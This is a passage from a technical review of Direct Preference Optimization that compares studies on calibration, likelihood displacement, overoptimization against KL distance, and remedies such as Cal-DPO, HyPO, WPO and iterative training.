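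Yuan and colleagues call this problem the training-inference mismatch and report that the two orderings agree on only about half of all pairs after DPO. Two unrelated orderings with the same accuracies as the Mistral model's at β = 0.1 would also agree about half the time.

The policy inherits the reference's wrong rankings, and this mismatch persists because the policy has moved too little to reverse them. With a smaller β, a pair needs a larger relative margin to reach the same loss, so the policy has to move further. Liu and colleagues confirmed that it moved further by showing that a smaller β left more tokens with large changes in log-probability. They varied β and kept the training recipe the same, so their result is better evidence about cause than a comparison of released models. A very small β can still be a poor choice, because at 0.005 the Tulu model's open-ended answers degenerated.

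Chen and colleagues also found that a model can get better at ranking pairs while its answers get worse. They tracked a Pythia 2.8B model through one epoch of DPO and had GPT-4 judge its answers to 500 training prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though test loss was still decreasing. Distance and training time grew together in this run, so their separate effects are unknown.

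A second experiment multiplied the reference margin in the loss by a factor γ, using nine values from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when γ was large but not when it was small. This is somewhat stronger evidence that moving away from the reference matters, but γ also changes which pairs get the most weight. Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

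### When the predicted preference becomes too certain

DPO predicts the probability that people prefer the chosen answer as σ(β × relative margin). This prediction is well calibrated if it matches the share of people who prefer that answer. When each pair has only one label, the growing margin pushes the prediction towards 100%, whatever the true share is.

Held-out accuracy gives a rough idea of how soon this becomes a problem. In Liu and colleagues' Mistral run with β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranked the preferred response higher in 71.8% of held-out pairs. If every held-out pair had the same relative margin, a margin of about 9 would give a predicted probability equal to that accuracy. A margin of 50 would give a predicted probability of 99.3%.

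The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\big|$$

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.25 and 0.05, so the error is 0.15.

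Direct measurements of calibration on preference pairs are scarce. The closest is in *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), which extends DPO to divergences other than the usual KL. The paper trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data with β at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and treated the choice between the two answers as a yes-or-no prediction. The calibration error rose during training, and rose less with a larger β.

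That is what one would expect if growing margins make the predictions overconfident, but it isn't clear which predictions the experiment measured. It computes probabilities by normalising the scores of the two strings, and the description doesn't specify whether it subtracts the reference's scores. If it doesn't, the experiment measured the policy's own preference between the two answers, which isn't supposed to match human preference frequencies even when the policy is optimal. If 70% of people prefer one answer, the reference is neutral and β is 0.1, the optimal policy margin is 8.5, which gives the preferred answer 99.98% of the probability that the two share. DPO's predicted preference at that margin is exactly 70%, so the policy would look very overconfident even though training had worked as intended.

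*Beyond Reverse KL* also proves that the divergence between two policies limits how much their calibration errors can differ. For KL, one policy's error can exceed the other's by at most 2√(2 KL), averaged over prompts. Calibration error is never above 1, so this limit is uninformative once the divergence passes 1/8. At 0.08 per token, roughly what *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* measured late in training, an answer passes that point by its second token. The theorem therefore guarantees good calibration for a policy very close to a well-calibrated reference, but doesn't show that a distant policy must be badly calibrated. The experiment with different values of β is better evidence that a weaker restraint raises the error, although β changes both the distance and the size of the margins.

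### Cal-DPO fixes the scale of the implicit reward

DPO's loss, like IPO's, allows the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers to fall together. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the implicit reward of the chosen answers dropped below zero in training runs on UltraFeedback and Reddit summaries. The policy had made the chosen answers less probable than they were under the reference, although their margin over the rejected ones kept growing.

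Their remedy adds a target for each answer separately. With a for the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference's, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(a_w - a_l) + \Big(a_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(a_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.1, the squared terms pull a_w towards 5 and a_l towards −5, so the chosen answer should end up about 148 times as probable as under the reference, and the rejected one about 1/148 as probable. The relative margin therefore settles near 10, twice the IPO target for the same coefficient.

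Xiao and colleagues call an implicit reward calibrated when it has the same scale as the true reward, which they distinguish from the calibration of a model's confidence. Since they usually don't know the true reward, they set a target of +1/2 for every chosen answer and −1/2 for every rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the chosen answer. Every pair gets the same targets, whether people all agree or split almost evenly. The first term of the loss also uses a different scale, because it leaves out β. At a relative margin of 10, it gives the chosen answer a 99.995% probability of being preferred. Cal-DPO stops the runaway growth, but it doesn't fit the predicted probabilities to observed preference frequencies, and the experiments don't compare the two.

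Cal-DPO performed better than DPO in the experiments. Starting from a fine-tuned Zephyr 7B model that solved 28.1% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the score to 21.8%, while Cal-DPO raised it to 34.9%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, DPO scored 10.5% and Cal-DPO 21.7%. With Cal-DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen answers stayed positive throughout. It seems useful to control which answers gain probability. But because Cal-DPO changes both the direction and the distance the policy moves, the results don't show that distance caused DPO's lower scores.

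Like IPO, Cal-DPO can pull a policy back towards the reference's wrong ranking. For the pair with a reference margin of −30, its target policy margin is about −20 when β = 0.1.

### Confidence in answers to questions

Most calibration measurements after preference training concern a model's confidence that its answer to a question is correct. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured a model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the tokens of its answer. Calibration error was between 0.017 and 0.097 for the base models and between 0.262 and 0.400 for the tuned ones.

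Instruction tuning includes several kinds of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO. The Tulu 3 models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, are more useful here because their developers released a checkpoint after each stage. Huang and colleagues counted wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. The count rose from 63 for the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO, and 852 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The largest proportional increase came from supervised fine-tuning, before any preference pairs or frozen reference were involved, so DPO added to a trend that had already begun.

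They also trained Mistral 7B Instruct with DPO for ten epochs. Between the first epoch and the tenth, calibration error rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Confident errors rose from 1,630 to a peak of 2,409 after eight epochs, then fell to 2,137. The model made 1,615 confident errors before DPO, so one epoch, the usual length of a DPO run, barely changed the count. Some counts differ between the paper's tables (for the third epoch, one gives 1,890 confident errors and another gives a rate that works out to about 2,046), so the trend is more dependable than the exact numbers.

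To test whether growing margins were responsible, Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on the relative margin in the loss, set lower where the reference is less certain. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, it stops changing the policy. After ten epochs, the capped version had a calibration error of 0.363, against 0.410 for standard DPO, and made 1,480 confident errors, against 2,137. Its accuracy was also 4.7 percentage points higher, which accounts for the whole difference in calibration error. The ceiling preserved accuracy and reduced extreme errors, but if both models were overconfident in every bin, it did not lower average confidence, which was about 84% for both.

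A model trained with SimPO, which uses no reference policy, still made 1,687 confident errors, within the range of the DPO runs. The effect of DPO also varied by model. Under DPO, the gap between the most likely first token and the second most likely grew steadily in Mistral but showed no runaway growth in Qwen3-8B.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one that developed Cal-DPO, tests two ways to repair calibration after preference training. The first, temperature scaling, divides the model's scores by a single constant and leaves its top answer unchanged. The second is further supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 questions with their correct answers. Calibration is measured from how the model divides its probability among the options of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the calibration error on 2,000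 other questions from the same datasets.

| Model | After preference training | With temperature scaling | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu (DPO) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| OLMo 2 7B (DPO) | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral 7B (DPO) | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| Vicuna 7B (RLHF) | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

Fine-tuning also raised accuracy slightly in all four models, and their scores on preference benchmarks barely changed. So a model doesn't have to be poorly calibrated to benefit from preference training. It is less certain how common poor calibration is. Xiao and colleagues call it universal, but they chose these four models partly for their poor calibration, and they mention that the official Llama 3.1 8B had decent calibration in their tests.

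The paper attributes this miscalibration to what it calls preference collapse. After training on a pair, the policy gives the chosen answer a larger share of the pair's probability than the share of people who prefer it. The paper suggests that the same thing then happens with options A to D in an exam question. This is plausible, and it would connect overconfidence about preferences with overconfidence about facts. But the optimal policy also collapses in this sense when β is small, as in the 70% preference example, and no experiment in the paper varies the collapse, or the distance from the reference, to test whether calibration changes too.

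In the clearest counterexample, *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data by three methods, for 1,600 steps each, and tested it on seven benchmarks. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for open questions, the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its own answer was correct. The table also includes AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5.

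| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO lowered the calibration error here, even on the TriviaQA questions without supporting documents, where the error fell from 0.255 to 0.172 although accuracy also fell, from 54.2% to 53.3%. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower error to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same, but the TriviaQA result shows that this can't be the full explanation. Almost all of the average fall in AUROC, which they take as a sign that DPO made confidence less informative, comes from GSM8K, where it went from 0.773 to 0.629. On the other six benchmarks, the rises and falls nearly cancel.

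Two features of the experiment may explain why DPO did so much better than in the Mistral runs. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning and was overconfident. The training data also covered the benchmark tasks and the self-evaluation question, whereas ordinary preference data mostly reflect which answers people or judges like.

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference between methods to the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to match how often each answer occurs in the data, while DPO rewards it for widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers. Their results fit this explanation better than one based on distance, since supervised fine-tuning gave the best calibration despite having no penalty for leaving the starting model. In the Tulu 3 models, however, supervised fine-tuning quadrupled confident errors, so the objective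 alone doesn't explain the miscalibration either. Testing the effect of distance would require comparing policies trained towards different targets but stopped at the same KL divergence from a shared reference, which none of these experiments did.

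## The view that the fixed data, not the reference, is at fault

A preference dataset contains very few of the answers that a language model could write. The version of UltraFeedback that many DPO experiments use has about 63,000 pairs of answers, one per prompt. Some researchers argue that a policy gets worse as it moves away from the reference because no comparison constrains what it does outside the dataset's pairs, and that a different reference would not supply the missing comparisons.

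### What the pairs leave undetermined

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two answers in a pair. Training on one pair per prompt therefore doesn't determine the total probability of those two answers, or how the policy divides the remaining probability among answers that nobody compared.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example. A prompt has three possible answers, and the data consist of two comparisons between the first and the second, with opposite verdicts. If the reference policy makes these two answers equally probable, every policy that also does so minimises the loss. This includes a policy that gives them 50% each and one that puts nearly all its probability on the third answer, which appears in no comparison. The conflicting verdicts matter only because they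 keep the loss-minimising margin between the first two answers finite. If the verdicts agreed, the margin would grow without limit, but the loss would still not constrain the total probability of the pair.

In practice, the network's shared parameters determine what the loss does not. A training step that changes the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of many others, for better or worse. In a toy experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned a small recurrent network on one sequence of actions and then trained it to prefer that sequence to another. DPO, IPO and SLiC (a related method with a different loss function) all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

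### Why the implicit reward falls on the reference's own answers

In many DPO runs, including the ones that motivated Cal-DPO, the chosen answers become less probable than they were under the reference. Some of this is arithmetic. Averaging the implicit reward r̂(x, y) over answers sampled from the reference gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\hat{r}(x,y)\big] = -\beta \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

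The average is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical, and negative as soon as they differ. In the earlier example, the reference gives A and B 50% each, and the policy gives them 90% and 10%. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward is 0.059 for A and −0.161 for B. The average is −0.051, which is −0.1 times the KL divergence of 0.51.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues apply this to the chosen answers. Developers often fine-tune the reference on those answers before DPO, so the chosen answers roughly resemble samples from the reference, and their average implicit reward should fall as the policy moves. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, find it more realistic to assume that the reference produced both answers in each pair. The average over chosen and rejected answers together is then −β KL(reference‖policy), at least on pairs held out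 from training. If the relative margin averages Δ, the chosen answers' log-probabilities change on average by

$$\frac{\Delta}{2} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

If the average margin is 10 and the divergence is 8, the chosen answers lose 3 and the rejected ones lose 13. The chosen answers gain probability only when the divergence is less than half the margin.

So a falling implicit reward is not in itself a sign of damage. It can even be a sign of success, if the best answer is missing from the data. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, the reference gives each a third, and the data compare only the first two. Suppose also that the model's scores have to lie on a straight line through the three. Learning that the second answer beats the first then raises the third most of all. Once the second leads the first by 2 in log-probability, the three probabilities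 are 2%, 12% and 87%. The chosen answer has lost almost two thirds of its probability to a better one. (Song and colleagues use this set-up, but their printed rewards make the unseen answer the worst of the three, apparently by mistake, so the order is reversed here.)

Song and colleagues then simulated 100 answers described by 16 shared features, with comparisons among only 50 of the answers. Under both DPO and reinforcement learning, the preferred answers in the data lost probability while the best answer, which was not in the data, gained it. In a second simulation, where the answers had no features in common, DPO raised the average probability of unseen answers, although nothing in the data indicated whether they were good.

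### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen answers' probability, and ask which answers become more likely instead. They started with the simplest case, a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement. After fine-tuning each model, they trained it with DPO to prefer one word to another, and repeated this with ten different prompts.

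The probability of the preferred word fell by at least 21 percentage points in every setting. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to as low as 3%, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes", which have the same meaning. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained.

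The explanation lies in how a language model scores words. It computes a vector h from the text so far and scores each word z by the inner product of h with a fixed vector W_z. The log-probability margin between two words is then the inner product of h with W_chosen − W_rejected, so training pushes h toward that difference. If the two words are similar, their vectors are too, and the subtraction cancels what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of the chosen word.

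A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose the first coordinate of a word's vector measures how negative the word is and the second how emphatic, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (1, 2) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), which points towards less emphasis and has no negation component. Suppose also that the three words start with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Moving h three units in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 3 and that of "Never" by 6, and leaves the score of "Yes" unchanged. The probabilities become 28% for "No", 0.2% for "Never" and 71% for "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 3, which lowers the loss, but the model's most likely answer is now "Yes".

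The reference plays almost no part in this. Razin and colleagues analyse any loss that depends on the policy margin, and the reference affects only how strongly the loss pushes the policy, not in which direction. Their single-token experiments gave similar results with IPO. This is the best evidence that some of the harm would remain with any reference.

For longer answers they derive a similarity score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H_w be the sum of the model's internal vectors at each position of the chosen answer and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Then

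$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, without exception, and in the lowest groups they gained. How much the two texts overlapped on the page did not predict the losses. The derivation treats the internal vectors as if training could adjust each one freely, so this test matters more than the proof. The raw score also partly reflects length, since it tends to be high when the rejected answer is the longer one.

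In the most worrying result, safety training with DPO made two models refuse unsafe prompts less often, although its only aim was to teach refusal. Razin and colleagues had Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts.

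Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented it, though it raised refusal rates less. Training on human-labelled answers from a range of other models also caused no displacement. The full set of pairs and the harmless 5% both came from the models themselves, so on-policy sampling neither prevented the harm nor made it inevitable. The harm seems to depend on how clearly the two answers in a pair differ, and a model that already behaves consistently will tend to produce pairs that hardly differ.

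Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, offer another explanation, based on the gradient. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_l)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_w)} = -\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}$$

As the rejected answer becomes less probable, its gradient grows without bound while the chosen answer's gradient vanishes. On this view, DPO degenerates into suppressing rejected answers, and the chosen answers, which share many tokens with the rejected ones, also become less probable.

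The formula is correct, but the imbalance comes from taking the gradients with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are equal and opposite, each of size βw, as in the gradient of the DPO loss. Yan and colleagues find that reward models, unlike DPO, have balanced gradients, but they differentiate the reward model's loss with respect to rewards, which correspond to log-probabilities. They acknowledge in their appendix that the gradients for individual tokens have the same scale. The part of their explanation that still holds is the overlap between the two answers, which Razin and colleagues describe more precisely.

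### How quality changes with distance

If policies drift towards answers that the data do not cover, quality should first improve and then decline, as researchers had already seen in RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second on its labels. They measured how the first model's scores changed as they optimised against the second, and fitted curves to the results.

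Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in DPO, IPO and SLiC, which have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, used seven values of β for each method, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. Plotted against the KL divergence from the reference, win rates rose to a peak and then fell. The curve that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning fitted these results too:

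$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where a and b are fitted constants, and the peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1). A parabola in d fitted about as well, so the results establish a hump but not its exact formula.

With a weak restraint, most of the 6.9B runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence rose. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and began to deteriorate almost at once. IPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO at the same setting and was less prone to overoptimisation, with little or none in the largest IPO model. As the average probability of chosen answers fell, win rates rose at first and then declined.

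The hump also appears among models after exactly one epoch, so it doesn't just reflect longer training. However, β changes the weight of every pair as well as the distance from the reference. For DPO and SLiC, neither the final loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was closely related to the win rate. This would be expected if the damage happens to answers outside the pairs, which neither measure covers, but the plots don't show which answers are responsible.

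The similarity to RLHF also shows that sampling alone has limits. In RLHF, the policy generates new answers throughout training, but a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons scores them, and quality still peaks and then declines. New answers help only to the extent that a person or model can judge them correctly.

### A KL penalty measured on the policy's own answers

Song and colleagues attribute the problem to DPO restraining the policy on the answers in the dataset rather than on the answers the policy writes. They prove that DPO comes close to the best policy if the dataset covers every answer that any policy might give. Without that coverage, they prove that even a nearly perfect fit to the data does not guarantee a good policy.

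Their counterexample has three answers, of which the reference produces only the first two. Suppose the implicit reward of both is too low by 0.01. With β = 0.1, the policy then gives each of them e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its correct probability, and gives the remaining 9.5% to the third answer. The margin between the first two is exactly right, so the loss is as low as it can be. But KL(policy‖reference) is infinite, because the reference gives the third answer a probability of zero. A real language model never gives an answer exactly zero probability, but even if the reference gave the third answer a probability of e^(−100), the same 0.01 error would produce a divergence of about 9.

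In RLHF, if the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, a policy that maximises the penalised objective diverges from the reference by at most 2R/β, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. DPO has no such bound because its implicit reward has no upper limit.

Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds the missing penalty. At each step the policy writes some answers, and training makes an answer less probable if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference does, and more probable otherwise. These answers don't need labels. The table shows results for summarising Reddit posts, averaged over three runs, with GPT-4 as judge.

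| Model | Method | Win rate | KL(policy‖reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

In general chat tests with Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions scored out of 10, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. HyPO's summaries still won less often than PPO's. HyPO avoids a reward model, but it takes more computation than DPO because the policy has to generate text during training and the reference has to score it.

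These results favour the view that the fixed data is at fault over the view that a frozen reference is harmful in itself, because HyPO keeps the reference frozen and ties the policy to it more tightly, and quality improves. However, the table has only one setting for each method, so it doesn't show whether DPO with a larger β would have done as well at the same divergence.

### Sampling new pairs

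A more direct remedy is to collect comparisons of answers that the policy itself generates. Online DPO does this continuously, while iterative DPO does it in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates several answers to each prompt, a preference model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs.

To test where the answers should come from, Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems and varied the source of the chosen and the rejected answers. The table gives the share of solutions that GPT-4 graded as fully correct on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on SuperCLUE-Math, which they used only for testing.

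| Chosen from | Rejected from | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 6.0% | 46.3% | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 7.9% | 52.8% | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 4.8% | 47.9% | 29.2% | 72.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen 7B | 4.3% | 41.2% | 28.2% | 74.8% |
| Dataset | Qwen 7B | 3.2% | 39.5% | 28.6% | 80.2% |

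Yan and colleagues conclude that on-policy pairs work best. In the 13B runs, which seem to support this strongly, the "on-policy" answers came from the 33B model, so the smaller model was partly learning from a stronger one. The paper treats the two models' outputs as nearly the same in distribution, but the geometric mean probability of the tokens in these answers was about 0.40 under the 13B model and 0.70 under the 33B model. For the 33B model, which had generated these answers, fully on-policy pairs beat fully off-policy pairs by 1.3 percentage points on MATH and tied with them on SuperCLUE. Mixed pairs did clearly worse on SuperCLUE.

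The log-probabilities also complicate the explanation of displacement, because the chosen answers lost probability only in the on-policy runs, which scored best, and gained it in all the others. This pattern is expected from the identity for the reference's own answers. But the probability of the rejected answers fell most slowly in the on-policy runs, and Yan and colleagues regard a slow fall as a healthy sign.

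Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, studied why iterative DPO beats offline DPO even when both start from the same comparisons. Iterative DPO samples new answers from the model and labels them with a preference model trained on the old data, a process that cannot add information about what people want. They trained Pythia models both ways on Anthropic's dialogue data, with a large reward model in place of human judges. Three rounds of iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both model sizes. But the separate preference model used in the iterative runs judged newly generated answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, although both started from the same fine-tuned model.

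Zhang and colleagues accept that on-policy answers probably help, but credit part of the gain to this better judge. Their method, DP3O, generates no new answers. It trains a preference model on the fixed pairs, then uses the model's probabilities as soft labels, such as 88% for one answer and 12% for the other, mixed with the original labels. They report results comparable to those of iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. Soft labels may also help because a label of 88%, like disagreement among labellers, gives the relative margin a finite optimum, which restores some of the KL restraint that unanimous labels remove. If DP3O's results hold up elsewhere, much of the problem attributed to a lack of fresh answers is due to labels that carry too little information.

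### Reweighting old pairs

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), which Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed in *WPO*, tries to get the benefit of on-policy data without sampling. Imagine drawing pairs of answers from the current policy and keeping only those that the dataset happens to contain. Each pair would turn up in proportion to the product of its two probabilities. WPO therefore multiplies each pair's DPO loss by w(x, y_w) w(x, y_l), where

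$$w(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and |y| is the number of tokens. The default version also divides each token's probability by the value expected for a token that the policy samples itself, so that the policy's own answers get weights near 1. Training treats the weights as constants and does not try to change them.

Averaging over tokens makes the method workable but very different from the thought experiment. If two 100-token answers have log-probabilities of −60 and −80, the policy is about 485 million times as likely to write the first, but their weights differ only by a factor of 1.22. Estimating the loss on the policy's own answers would also require dividing each answer's weight by the probability that the original source assigned to that answer. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from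 Human Feedback* (2025) points out that WPO is not a correct off-policy correction, but found that it consistently improved on DPO.

Zhou and colleagues report length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over five runs. The hybrid data combine answers from the starting model with answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

| Data | Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
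| Off-policy (UltraFeedback) | DPO | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| Off-policy (UltraFeedback) | WPO | 24.4% | 33.8% |
| Hybrid | DPO | 37.9% | 44.2% |
| Hybrid | WPO | 42.0% | 45.8% |

Reweighting takes almost no extra computation, because training computes these probabilities anyway, and it adds 4 to 6 points on old data. Changing the data adds 16 or 17 points, but part of that gain comes from GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote some of the new answers and labelled all of them. WPO did better with purely on-policy data than with off-policy data on Llama, but slightly worse on Mistral, whose own answers were poorer.

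Weighting by the rejected answer alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the chosen answer alone usually did worse than plain DPO. Zhou and colleagues infer that the rejected answers are the ones that should be on-policy. Yan and colleagues found no such advantage when they paired the model's own wrong answers with solutions from the dataset. But they changed where the answers came from, not just their weights, and the dataset solutions were very improbable under the models they trained.

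### The reference margin stays where it was

The main reply to the data view is that none of these remedies changes a pair's reference margin. WPO multiplies the usual DPO weight, σ(−β(m − m_ref)), by a new one. For the pair with a reference margin of −30 and a policy margin of −10, the DPO weight is still 0.119 at β = 0.1, although the policy prefers the wrong answer. WPO can lower the total weight further, because the chosen answer in such a pair is often improbable, and WPO gives improbable answers low weights. At the average log-probabilities of the 33B Baichuan2 model, and without the default adjustment, a pair made of a dataset solution and one of the model's own answers would get about a third of the weight of a pair made of two of the model's own answers. HyPO's penalty acts on different answers, but it pulls the policy towards the reference wherever the two disagree, including where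 the reference is wrong.

The reply is only partly right, because new pairs do get new reference margins. If both answers are sampled from the reference, there is no systematic reason for one to be far less probable under it. In the experiments with the 33B model, the average log-probability per token differed by only 0.003 between chosen and rejected answers when both were sampled from the model. When the chosen answer came from the dataset, its average was 1.08 lower than that of the rejected answer. Over 100 tokens, these differences give reference margins of 0.3 and −108. Sampling from the reference therefore removes the most extreme pessimistic pairs, though individual pairs can still have large margins of either sign.

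That advantage shrinks as the policy moves. In later rounds the policy writes the answers, but margins are still measured against the unchanged reference, so new pairs no longer start with a relative margin of zero. If the policy wrote the same two answers and a person labelled them again, the pair would enter training with the same weight of 0.119. Many iterative methods avoid this by resetting the reference between rounds, but then their gains can't be credited to the data alone.

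*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives theoretical support for keeping the original reference. It studies online DPO in which the policy keeps collecting new comparisons while every update uses the first reference, and proves that the total reward lost by choosing the top-ranked answer stays bounded however many rounds there are. The proof assumes exact optimisation, a class of reward functions that contains the true one, and a clear gap between the best answer and the rest. It also ranks answers by the learned reward, which in DPO is the implicit reward, with the reference's log-probability subtracted. Users normally receive answers sampled from the policy instead, and these are still influenced by the reference's probabilities.

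## The view that a fixed reference works if chosen and weighted well

WPO and HyPO leave the reference frozen, as do most people who train models with DPO. This keeps the objective the same throughout training. If the reference moved, the relative margins and the loss would change even when the policy did not. A program can also compute the reference's log-probabilities once and store them. And the reference is usually a model that its developers have already tested, so they know what the policy is staying close to.

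On this view, the problems blamed on freezing the reference come mostly from choosing β or the reference badly. Liu and colleagues varied both, and also tried removing the reference.

### How strong the restraint should be

Liu and colleagues trained each model on UltraFeedback for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The table gives length-adjusted win rates (%) against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, which has roughly 800 instructions.

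| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 5.52 |
| 0.001 | – | – | degenerate |

The best values of β are a fifth to a tenth of the usual 0.1, but the workable range is narrow. Tulu 2 scores best at 0.02, and at 0.01 it already scores lower than it did before DPO. With 800 instructions, a score near 15% has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, so Mistral's dip at 0.05 and the rises and falls in Qwen2's scores probably mean little.

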